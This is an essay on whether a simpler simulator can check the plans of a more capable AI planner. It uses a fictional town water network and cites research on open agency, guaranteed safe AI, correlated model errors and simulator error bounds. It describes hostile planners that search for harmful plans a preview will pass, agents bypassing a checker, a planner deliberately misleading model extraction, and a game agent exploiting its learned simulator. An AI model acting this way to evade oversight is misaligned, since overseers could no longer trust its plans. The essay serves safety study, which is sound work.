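# Can a Weaker Simulator Check the Plans of a More Capable Planner?

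## Planners, simulators and previews

A preview is a trial run of a plan in a simulator, used to decide whether to carry the plan out. The *planner* proposes the plan. Today it is often an AI, such as a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) with access to tools. The *simulator* is any model that takes a plan and a starting state and returns predicted consequences. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent about to click "Purchase" on a shopping site. The agent first uses a model of the site to predict the next page. If the predicted page contains an error message or a charge that nobody meant to accept, the agent changes course without clicking on the real site.

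A preview is easy to trust when the simulator predicts outcomes better than the planner, but less so when the planner has more knowledge than the simulator, as we would expect of very capable AI. According to one argument, the preview then catches only the harms that the simulator models better than the planner, so it becomes less useful as planners improve. How far this is right depends on what happens inside a preview and on what "less capable" means.

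### From proposal to decision

Suppose that every evening an AI proposes the next day's schedule for a town's water network. The schedule sets which pumps run in which hours, at what speed, and how far each valve opens. Before it reaches the pumps, a hydraulic simulator runs it, solving the equations for flow and pressure in the pipes. The best-known hydraulic simulator is EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) says it has become the standard in the field.

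The simulator takes in the plan, here a list of 24 hourly settings, a₀ to a₂₃. It also takes in the starting state s₀, which is the level in each tank and the pressure around the network at midnight, as recorded by the utility's meters. Finally, it needs a forecast of how much water people will draw. If the planner supplied this forecast, the planner's mistakes would carry over into the check.

The simulator then steps through the day. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general form of a step as sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e), meaning that the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends on the present state, the action and the environment e. Here p describes the real world. The simulator uses an approximation, q, and the preview applies q 24 times in a row to predict the day hour by hour.

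A harm test checks this course for harmful outcomes. In the town's case, these are pressure below 20 pounds per square inch (psi) or above 100 psi anywhere, or any tank below its reserve. A decision rule might then approve the schedule if every value stays well inside the limits, reject it if any value crosses one, and refer it to a human operator if a value comes close to one, such as a lowest pressure of 21 psi. If the simulator works with probabilities, the rule can set a maximum for the estimated chance of harm.

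The pressure limits come from a real study, *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models read event schedules and weather reports and set targets for a water network, while a smaller trained model chose the pump speeds and valve positions. The study used the EPANET simulator to train and test the controller, but not to approve or reject schedules. Its results suggest that an approval step would have found violations. On a benchmark network of 97 nodes, the best version of the controller had a violation rate of 7.57% for the upper pressure limit and 14.95% for the lower one, even though it had trained in the same simulator used to measure those rates.

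A planner can repair a rejected plan. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of AI agents, a module called the Action Simulator starts from an agent's present state, simulates a sequence of actions and returns the first step that breaks a constraint. The agent tries simple fixes, and if these fail, it uses its memory of past successes and failures to patch the plan. The module checks for problems that would stop the plan from working, such as a shortage of resources. A safety preview can use the same method, but it has to check for consequences that the planner may have no reason to avoid.

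Now let the AI in the invented town find a cheaper schedule, one that pushes water backwards through an old main for two hours before dawn. Sediment has settled in that pipe over many years, and the reversed flow stirs it up. By breakfast the taps on several streets run brown. The simulator computed the pressures and tank levels correctly, and all of them stayed within the limits. It has no variable for sediment, so nothing in its output could have triggered the test. The result is a *false pass*: a harmful plan that the preview approves. Harm occurs under p and none appears under q. (The opposite mistake, rejecting a harmless plan, costs money and patience.)

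A false pass can have causes other than a missing variable. The simulator may treat a corroded pipe as smooth and predict 24 psi where the real pressure will be 17. Or it may correctly predict that a tank will overflow, but the harm test has no rule about overflows.

A preview can also fail simply because the planner bypasses it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that learns unfamiliar video games by writing a program that reproduces their rules. A plan executor runs each plan in both this program and the real game, compares the two after every step and stops at the first mismatch. But the agent also has direct access to the game, so it can skip the executor, and only its instructions forbid this. In the town, a preview counts as a check only if the pumps reject any schedule that has not passed it.

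The game-playing agent's simulator consists of software rules, and the town's consists of physical equations. A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned from data how a world behaves. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a locked room that must either break down a reinforced metal door or crawl through a narrow air vent. The agent cannot tell by looking which will work, and neither choice is reversible, so it tries both in the learned model and then takes the vent. All simulators leave out most of the world. By Zhu's definition, a model need only capture the properties that its purpose requires. The town's simulator was built to keep pressures safe, so omitting sediment was not a mistake. The omission became a problem when the town used the simulator to check whether a schedule was harmless.

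### Why separate planning from checking

A planner asked whether its plan is safe would answer from the same information and aims that produced the plan, and outsiders would have no other evidence. If the planner instead has to submit its plan in a form that another system can run, people can examine that system at leisure, test it against past records, and keep it when they replace the planner.

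Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, bases a design on this idea in *The Open Agency Model*. He proposes dividing up the work of the single agent usually assumed in discussions of AI risk, which sets its goals, plans in private and acts. Generative models produce many plans on request, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the rest, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps while others monitor the results. People choose the plan, which the companion essay *Role Architectures* describes as a human function with AI support. One reader of the first essay objected that such a system might be too slow and expensive to compete with a single agent. Another guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times the hardware. The figure is only a guess, but it seems right that the system would need more hardware.

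The planner and critics could defeat the design by colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 restatement, Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the actors become more numerous and diverse and the channels between them narrow, since a single dissenting critic can expose a bad plan. A hydraulic simulator has no aims, so it has no reason to collude, but it can't check anything outside hydraulics.

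David Dalrymple's (davidad's) December 2022 post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* works out the separation in more technical detail. It keeps three activities apart: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. A "verified simulator" searches for ways the current plan could go wrong and feeds these cases back into the planner's training. The people affected then receive a report on what the plan would do, alongside a forecast of the world without it, and decide whether to go ahead. To show that such a split need not reduce capability, Dalrymple points to MuZero, a game-playing program that plans inside a model it has learned and that he thinks could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. This is thin support, because a town, unlike Go, doesn't run on a few fixed rules.

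*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea. It calls for a *world model*, which predicts the effects of an AI's output; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects mathematically; and a *verifier*, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The first two correspond to the simulator and the harm test. A preview tries one plan from one starting state, while the verifier aims for a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that covers every case the model allows.

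Such guarantees often concern a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions as events unfold, whereas the town's schedule is a fixed list. This affects checking because a simulator can run a fixed list once for each demand forecast, while a rule such as "start the third pump when the east tank is half empty" produces a different list depending on how the day goes.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, overestimating them where feasible, but they do not require it to be complete. By that standard, the town's simulator is adequate for a specification that mentions only pressures and tank levels. It would be inadequate if the specification added "no discoloured water", because no combination of the simulator's variables expresses that condition. Whether anyone can build good enough world models for harder settings, with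 people and economies in them, is still disputed.

Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His programme, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would fully understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. ARIA later changed the plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that there was much less reason to train special ones for the programme. In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, reports moving £18 million from that training to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The basic arrangement remains the same. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive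 Revolution podcast, Dalrymple likens unsafe AI to uranium, which is useful inside a containment vessel that lets out only what has passed a check.

None of these proposals requires the checker to be weaker than the planner. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that very capable models could fill any of the roles. The reason to prefer a weaker checker is that people want to understand it. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit the mathematical models that a certificate depends on, and a model that people can audit line by line will tend to be simpler than the newest planner. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that interpretability and predictive accuracy may conflict in some cases.

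### Less capable at what?

The *capability gap* between a planner and a simulator has a size and direction only for a specific point of comparison. A pocket calculator is less capable than a mathematician by almost any overall measure, but the mathematician still uses one to multiply two seven-digit numbers. For planners and simulators, at least four points of comparison need to be distinguished.

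Breadth of knowledge is how much of the world a system represents. The town's planner has far broader knowledge than the simulator. The planner can read weather reports, the football calendar and thirty years of maintenance records, including the one about sediment in the old main. The simulator represents only pipes, pumps, valves, tanks and water.

The weaker simulator may still be more accurate than the planner about a given variable. Wen and colleagues judged language models poorly suited to producing exact quantities, so they had theirs pick one of five levels of water demand. For the pressure at a particular junction at 7 a.m., the simulator's figure is more likely to be right than such a model's, provided that the simulator's description of the pipes is correct. Accuracy also depends on how far ahead one looks. According to a bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is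 wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per hour, the bound for a 24-hour schedule is about 79%.

Depth of search is how many alternatives a system compares and how many moves ahead it looks. A planner may compare thousands of schedules before it proposes one, while a plain simulator only runs the schedule it is given. Some simulators do search, however, and davidad's verified simulator looks for the worst cases itself. Some AI planners also search poorly. Wen and colleagues note that language models often get stuck on solutions that are only better than similar ones.

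Computing power, the amount of computation each side can use on a plan, is the easiest gap to close. The utility can run tomorrow's schedule overnight against a thousand demand forecasts, which makes up for some of the search that the simulator lacks and some of the uncertainty in its inputs. The extra runs do not add breadth, though. The flow in the old main would reverse in all thousand runs, but none would show the brown water.

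## The argument that a weaker simulator adds nothing, and when it holds

The town's AI had read the maintenance record about sediment in the old main. If it had been instructed to avoid brown water and had worked out what reversed flow does to sediment, it would have rejected the schedule before anyone ran a simulation. Such a planner submits only the schedules in which it found nothing wrong. The simulator then has to find harm that a better-informed system looked for and missed, which is hard for a program that covers only hydraulics.

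Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The planner drops every plan that it foresees to be harmful before it submits anything.
2. The simulator predicts no harm that the planner does not also foresee.
3. So if a harmful plan reaches the simulator, the simulator does not predict the harm.
4. So the preview approves every harmful plan it receives, except by luck, and all it can otherwise do is reject harmless ones.

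The reasoning is valid. If the simulator predicted the harm in a submitted plan, the planner would have foreseen it too and dropped the plan. The argument also gives a reason to expect previews to lose value as the planner learns more, even if the simulator stays the same, because with each gain in knowledge the planner stops submitting some plans that the simulator used to catch. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio holds a related view, that a guardrail must be as capable as the agent it guards.

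The argument's premises still need to be checked. The planner's aims determine whether it drops harmful plans. The simulator may be able to predict something the planner missed, depending on what each of them gets wrong.

### Careful, indifferent and hostile planners

Suppose the town's AI drafts 10,000 schedules, 1,000 of which would do some harm. If the simulator were run on all 10,000, it would catch 700 of the harmful ones and miss 300.

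A *careful planner*, as assumed in the argument, drops the plans it foresees to be harmful. Suppose it recognises 800 of the 1,000. The remaining 200 go to the simulator, which will approve them all if the argument is right.

An *indifferent planner* ignores harm. If the town has told its AI only to cut the electricity bill, the AI may know that low pressure can let dirty groundwater into the pipes, but nothing in its task makes it act on this. It submits all 1,000 harmful schedules, and the simulator stops 700. Even a simulator that missed 90% of harmful schedules would stop 100. The argument depends on comparing how well the planner and the simulator foresee harm, but that comparison is irrelevant here because the planner doesn't use its superior knowledge to filter out harmful schedules.

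A real planner is likely to be careful about some harms and indifferent to others, so we have to check whether the argument applies to each harm separately. The town's AI might avoid flooding a street, because that is an obvious disaster, but ignore wear on the pumps. A crude simulator that counts how often each pump starts and stops may then be well worth running, even if the AI knows a lot about pumps.

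A *hostile planner* looks for harmful plans that the preview will approve. It avoids the 700 schedules that the simulator would catch and submits from the other 300. The simulator's error rate is then of very little use to the town. Even if the simulator missed only 3% of harmful schedules, the planner would have 30 to choose from and would need only one, provided that it could tell which they were. Broad knowledge helps it identify them. For example, a planner that knows about the sediment, and knows that the simulator has no variable for it, can deduce that reversing the old main will pass. An indifferent planner can also end up submitting harmful schedules that the simulator misses if it searches hard enough against the simulator, since search tends to find the simulator's errors.

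The preview still limits what a hostile planner can do. If the simulator computes pressure correctly, the planner can't burst a main through excess pressure, though it can discolour the water, which the simulator doesn't model. How useful this limit is depends on how bad the worst unmodelled harm is.

The town usually can't tell whether its planner is careful or hostile, because a careful AI that overlooked the sediment would submit the same schedule as a hostile AI that counted on it. This is a reason to keep a preview even when the planner seems careful. The argument that a weaker simulator adds nothing doesn't address this reason, because it is based on the assumption that the planner is careful.

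### Missing the same plans

The argument is strongest for the careful planner. The argument assumes that the simulator predicts no harm beyond what the planner foresees, which is easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that the simulator is less accurate than the planner. In the example, the simulator is less accurate, since it misses 30% of harmful schedules and the planner misses 20%. But these figures don't determine how many of the planner's 200 misses the simulator would catch.

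With the same accuracies, the simulator could pass anywhere from none to all of the 200 harmful schedules that the planner missed. If its errors are independent of the planner's, it misses 30% of the 200, as it does of any other harmful schedules, which reduces the false passes from 200 to 60. If the 300 harmful schedules that the simulator misses include all 200, they all pass and the argument is right. If the 300 all lie among the 800 that the planner had already dropped, none of the 200 pass.

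The argument holds only if the probability that the simulator misses a harmful plan, given that the planner missed it, is 1. *Correlated errors*, the tendency of planner and simulator to be wrong about the same plans, raise that probability. Suppose we mark each harmful schedule 1 for each system that misses it and 0 for each system that catches it. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between the two systems' marks, about 115 harmful schedules get through, compared with 60 at zero correlation. At 0.5, about 152 get through.

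The simulator's false alarms matter too. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the 9,000 harmless schedules, the town investigates 900 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the town also investigates the 140 harmful schedules the simulator catches, so about one rejection in seven is justified. If the errors overlap completely, the town investigates 900 schedules and finds no harmful ones.

Overlap can be complete by design. Suppose the careful planner has its own copy of the simulator, with the same inputs, and runs every schedule through it before submitting. The planner has then already seen everything the preview could show, so the preview only confirms that the planner took notice. The simulator still helps, since the planner would miss more without it, but it helps during planning rather than during the check. Overlap is also nearly complete if the simulator was trained to imitate the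 planner's own predictions. A less obvious cause is shared data. If the utility's records show a valve as open when it is stuck shut, the planner that reads the records and the simulator configured from them will both be wrong about every schedule that depends on that valve.

### How often models err together

Most of the measurements of overlap concern language models, and they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to check one language model with another.

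*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors, and gives 0 if they match. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to be explained by the difficulty of the questions that more accurate models still get wrong.

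The researchers also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, with no answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they still found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

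A different experiment in the same paper comes closest to measuring what a weaker model can add to a stronger one. Goel and colleagues paired small models trained for a task with larger models, over 15 language tasks. A larger model trained on the correct answers reached about 86% accuracy on average, and the small one about 79%. They estimate that always using whichever model was right would give about 89%. So the small model was right on roughly a fifth of the questions that the large one got wrong, whereas with independent errors it would have been right on nearly four fifths of them. If harmful schedules behaved like these questions, a simulator with that much overlap would let through about 158 of the 200, compared with 60 if the errors were independent and all 200 if the simulator added nothing. Using the small model's extra knowledge is a separate difficulty, since someone has to know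 which model to believe.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of accurate models, whoever made them. Using a checker from a different company does not reliably prevent shared errors. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement of a link between the two.

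Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, scoring other models by agreement with the judge's own answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. A weak checker will similarly reject some of a stronger planner's good plans because the planner understood something the checker did not.

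Forecasting is closer to predicting consequences than answering exam questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it hardly changed when the analysis left out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Any group of forecasters will show some correlation, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites earlier work that puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

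The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about five in six of the best model's errors, some other model had the right answer. A few of those answers will have been lucky guesses. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give, but a preview can refer a plan to a person whenever one checker objects. This would cause false alarms, and a great many of them with fourteen checkers of varying quality.

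None of this work measures how much a language model's errors overlap with those of a simulator made of equations or software rules. The overlap should be smaller than between two language models, which learn from much the same text, because a hydraulic simulator goes wrong for reasons such as a bad estimate of how rough a pipe is. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker that is far less capable than any language model by ordinary standards. It decides whether a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system) is valid without running it. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. The parts that check syntax and whether the named program exists caught half of all the errors and raised no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the part that checks a command's options against the program's help text,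 which is sometimes incomplete. These figures measure only the checker's accuracy, and a careful model might already have weeded out many of the same commands. A valid command can also delete the wrong folder. The study therefore makes it plausible that a simple checker can catch what a language model misses, but it doesn't show how often.

### What a competent planner has to know

If capable planners came to know everything about their surroundings, overlap would no longer matter, because a careful planner would make no mistakes for a simulator to catch. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) might seem to suggest that planners are heading this way. It shows that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and that outsiders can recover this model just by watching which actions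 the agent chooses. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring some state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences ("do this sequence or that one"). A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

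A *bounded agent* has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best probability any agent could achieve. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a bounded agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained.

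The proof recovers P by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the town's AI thinks it is that reversing the old main will turn the water brown. We ask it to open valve A or valve B, then reverse the main 25 times, taking as long as it likes between attempts. If it opens A first, it succeeds if the water turns brown at most k times, and if it opens B first, it succeeds if the water turns brown more than k times. The first valve it opens therefore shows which side of the bet it has taken. We repeat this with k rising from 0, and the agent eventually switches from B to A. A perfect agent switches at the median number of times the water would turn brown in 25 attempts, which is close to 25P, so the switch gives an estimate of P. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but switching much too early or late would mean choosing bets with much worse odds, which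 would break its performance guarantee.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals (get into position and act, then see the outcome), and the choice of valve uses one, so 25 attempts need a depth of 51. Writing P̂ for the estimate, the theorem states:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, an event with P = 0.5 gives an error bound of about 0.105, so the estimate lies between 0.39 and 0.61. An event with P = 0.01 gives a smaller bound of about 0.021, but this is about twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero falls well within the bound.

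If brown water follows a reversal one time in a hundred, the chance of seeing none in 25 attempts is about 78%, so a good agent bets on "never". For any event with a probability below about 2.5%, every agent that meets the standard must bet on "never" in these 25-attempt goals, including an agent that believes the event is impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent is less than perfect, or its goals have limited depth, there can be low-probability transitions that it is not required to learn. If the town ran a schedule every day that turned the water brown one day in a hundred, it would have brown water three or four times a year.

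So a planner can be highly competent, in a precise sense, and still be ignorant of rare events. A checker could therefore help where checking is most useful, since many of the harms people worry about are rare. But the bound only limits how wrong the recovered model can be. It doesn't show that any particular planner is wrong, and the town's AI may know the odds of brown water exactly from thirty years of records. A simulator that learned from the same limited experience would probably miss rare events too. To help, it needs another source of knowledge about them, such as equations that predict what happens when two pumps fail together, whether or not they ever have.

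The theorem's assumptions leave other cases where a weaker simulator could add something. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible disasters, the outcomes a preview most needs to catch. The probabilities must also stay the same over time, but in a water system they change as pipes corrode. Finally, the agent must be competent at every kind of goal up to its depth. An AI that is excellent at keeping costs down and pressure within limits, but has never been asked to control the colour of the water, does not meet this definition. A second theorem in the paper shows that agents competent only at goals one step ahead do not need a world model, and that their choices give no information about P.

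Later papers relax some of these conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. At one half or above, an agent can toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing. The guarantee is looser, with an error bound of about 0.19 for P = 0.5 and about 0.087 for P = 0.01 at the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1. A second method in the paper uses simpler goals, and its error shrinks faster as depth increases, but it too estimates very small probabilities as zero.

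The extension to agents that cannot see the whole environment has a limitation that matters for the town. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An AI that receives feedback only on cost, pressure and tank levels could therefore become very good at its job and learn nothing about sediment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a range of tasks, and also derives a predictive model from that. But the agent must learn only the distinctions that separate "high-margin outcomes", meaning cases where one bet is clearly better than the other, so it can keep a good average while being wrong about things that seldom decide a bet.

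### Taking the simulator from the planner

Richens and colleagues suggest using their result for safety. People may be unable to build simulators as fast as planners improve, but if a capable planner's choices encode a model of the world, people could extract that model and use it to check plans. The model would become more accurate as the planner became more capable.

The experiment tested the extraction in a small artificial environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with the least experience and a goal depth of 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and depths of 200 or more. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, yet the average error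 still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the agents had learned explicit models and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the queries can recover an existing model, while only the proof supports the claim that every capable agent has one. A mean error of 0.031 is also large for rare events, about three times the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event.

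The method also scales poorly, because it estimates each combination of state, action and outcome separately. The experiment had 2,000 combinations, but a water network with ten tanks, each at one of ten levels, already has ten billion states. The queries also require a planner that accepts any goal outsiders give it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that this line of work assumes the agent is told its task. The paper instead studies agents that have to infer their situation from their own history, and whose knowledge of the world is in their memory rather than in their responses to stated goals.

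Suppose someone solved these problems and the town had a simulator extracted from its own AI. If the planner is indifferent, the simulator would be close to ideal, because it would check each schedule using all the knowledge the planner had but ignored. If the planner is careful, the simulator would add almost nothing, because it would share the planner's blind spots as well as its knowledge, and the argument's premise about foresight would be true by design. If the planner is hostile, the extracted model may be wrong. The theorem describes an agent that does its best on whatever goal it receives. A planner that deliberately loses some of the bets, such as those about the old main, is not a bounded agent, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the model that the queries return.

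## How a planner's search finds the simulator's errors

In the examples so far, the town's simulator had a fixed error rate, missing 300 of 1,000 harmful schedules. But an error rate describes a simulator only on the plans used to measure it, and a planner that searches does not submit typical plans. It drafts many and submits the one that scores best. A plan can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it, and a harder search finds more plans of both kinds.

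### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the town's AI is choosing among schedules that would all really produce a lowest network pressure of 19 psi, just under the limit of 20. The simulator's predictions for each schedule average 19 psi, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 psi. If the AI submits the schedule with the highest predicted pressure, that prediction averages 20.7 psi when there are three schedules, 23.1 when there are 30, and 25.5 when there are 1,000. The average rises with the number of schedules, even though the schedules are no better and the simulator is no less accurate.

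James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks as the true values move apart, to 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation.

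The town's AI is more likely to look for the cheapest schedule that passes than for the one with the highest pressure, and this makes things worse. Pumping raises pressure but costs money, so the cheapest drafts tend to have too little pressure. The cheapest draft that passes will often have low pressure that the simulator has overestimated.

The usual correction is to discount good scores according to how noisy they are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on statistics, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which in effect pulls each estimate towards the average of its group. Suppose the true lowest pressure averages 18 psi across the AI's drafts, with a standard deviation of 2 psi, and the simulator's error has the same standard deviation. Then on average half of any predicted difference from 18 psi is error. If the simulator predicts 21 psi, the corrected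 estimate is 19.5 psi, and the town should reject the schedule. But this correction requires the town to know the average and spread of true pressures across the AI's drafts. It also assumes that the errors follow the same bell curve for every draft, which is false if the planner has found a serious fault in the simulator.

### How small errors grow

A simulator predicts step by step, so an error in one hour carries over into the next. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, a standard result called the *simulation lemma* puts an upper limit on how wrong a simulator can be about a policy's total result, given how wrong it is about single steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

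Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the tightest possible version of the lemma. They take the smaller of the real and simulated probabilities for each possible next state and add these up to get what they call the overlap, which is 1 if the two agree completely. If the overlap for one step is at least 1 − ε in every state, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. With hourly steps and ε = 1%, this lower bound is 79% after 24 hours, the same figure that the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues gave for the town's schedule, and 18% after a week.

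The overlap also limits the error in a plan's total score. Suppose the town scores a schedule by the number of hours in which every pressure stays within limits. With ε = 1%, the simulator's expected score can be wrong by up to 2.8 hours over a day and up to 87 hours over a week, so the maximum error is about 30 times as large for a plan seven times as long. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the error bound in the original lemma as growing quadratically with the length of the plan.

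Errors this large occur when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a valve has a 1% chance of jamming each hour and stays jammed, and the simulator doesn't model jamming. After a week, the real valve has probably jammed (an 82% chance), while the simulated one still works. Other mistakes fade. For example, if operators fill a tank to the top every night, a wrong prediction of yesterday's level hardly matters today. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that covers both cases. If a difference between two states can grow by at most a factor K per step, one-step errors of at most Δ add up to at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. With an error of 1 cm in tank level per hourly step, the total never exceeds 10 cm if K = 0.9, but can reach 88 cm in a day if K = 1.1.

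All these bounds need the one-step error to be small in every state that matters, but the survey points out that the largest error over all states is hard to measure in practice. The utility can instead measure the average error on schedules it has already run. For example, a simulator that is perfect in 99 of every 100 recorded hours and useless in the hundredth, when flow through the old main is unusually slow, has an average error of about 1%. It would be useless in every hour of a new schedule that kept the flow that slow all day, so the 1% average does not predict its error on that schedule.

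The survey therefore gives a second lemma, with an extra term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the one that produced the simulator's data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the one-step errors along the path that the policy takes in the real world. It argues that because no bound can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, progress has to come from training simulators differently, and it proposes a minimax objective, which targets the worst case instead of the average. The worst case matters more for better planners. The town bought its AI to find schedules that its operators had not thought of, and those have the least data behind them.

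### Trying again after a rejection

Suppose each variant of a harmful schedule has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing the simulator, independent of the other variants. If the planner submits n variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1% for 10 variants, about 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000.

The AI doesn't have to be hostile to make thousands of attempts. If it only wants a cheaper schedule, it will keep changing a rejected one until it passes. If the simulator reports 19 psi at some junction, the AI can run a pump for longer, which fixes the problem. It can also move the lowest pressure to a street where the simulator underestimates the roughness of the pipes, which hides the problem and uses no extra electricity. Both changes pass the preview, and an AI trying to save money will choose the cheaper one.

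Independence is a strong assumption, and real retries can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. If the simulator computes high pressures correctly, it rejects every variant that would burst a main, however many the AI submits. If the AI learns from each rejection, it may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

### Agents that exploited learned simulators

In a well-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned simulator (*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, 2018). In the game, built on the shooter Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded games played at random, then trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller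 then learned to play using these predictions in place of the real game, through an evolutionary search that tested many versions of it and made new ones from the best.

In early runs the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move so as to extinguish it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by adjusting the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the predictions, and trained a controller at each of five values:

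| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned game | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game. So a preview at the lowest temperature would have shown a nearly perfect score for a controller that was slightly worse than random. Extra randomness helped because a trick that depends on one exact response from the simulator fails when the responses vary. Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less, and its score in the real game fell.

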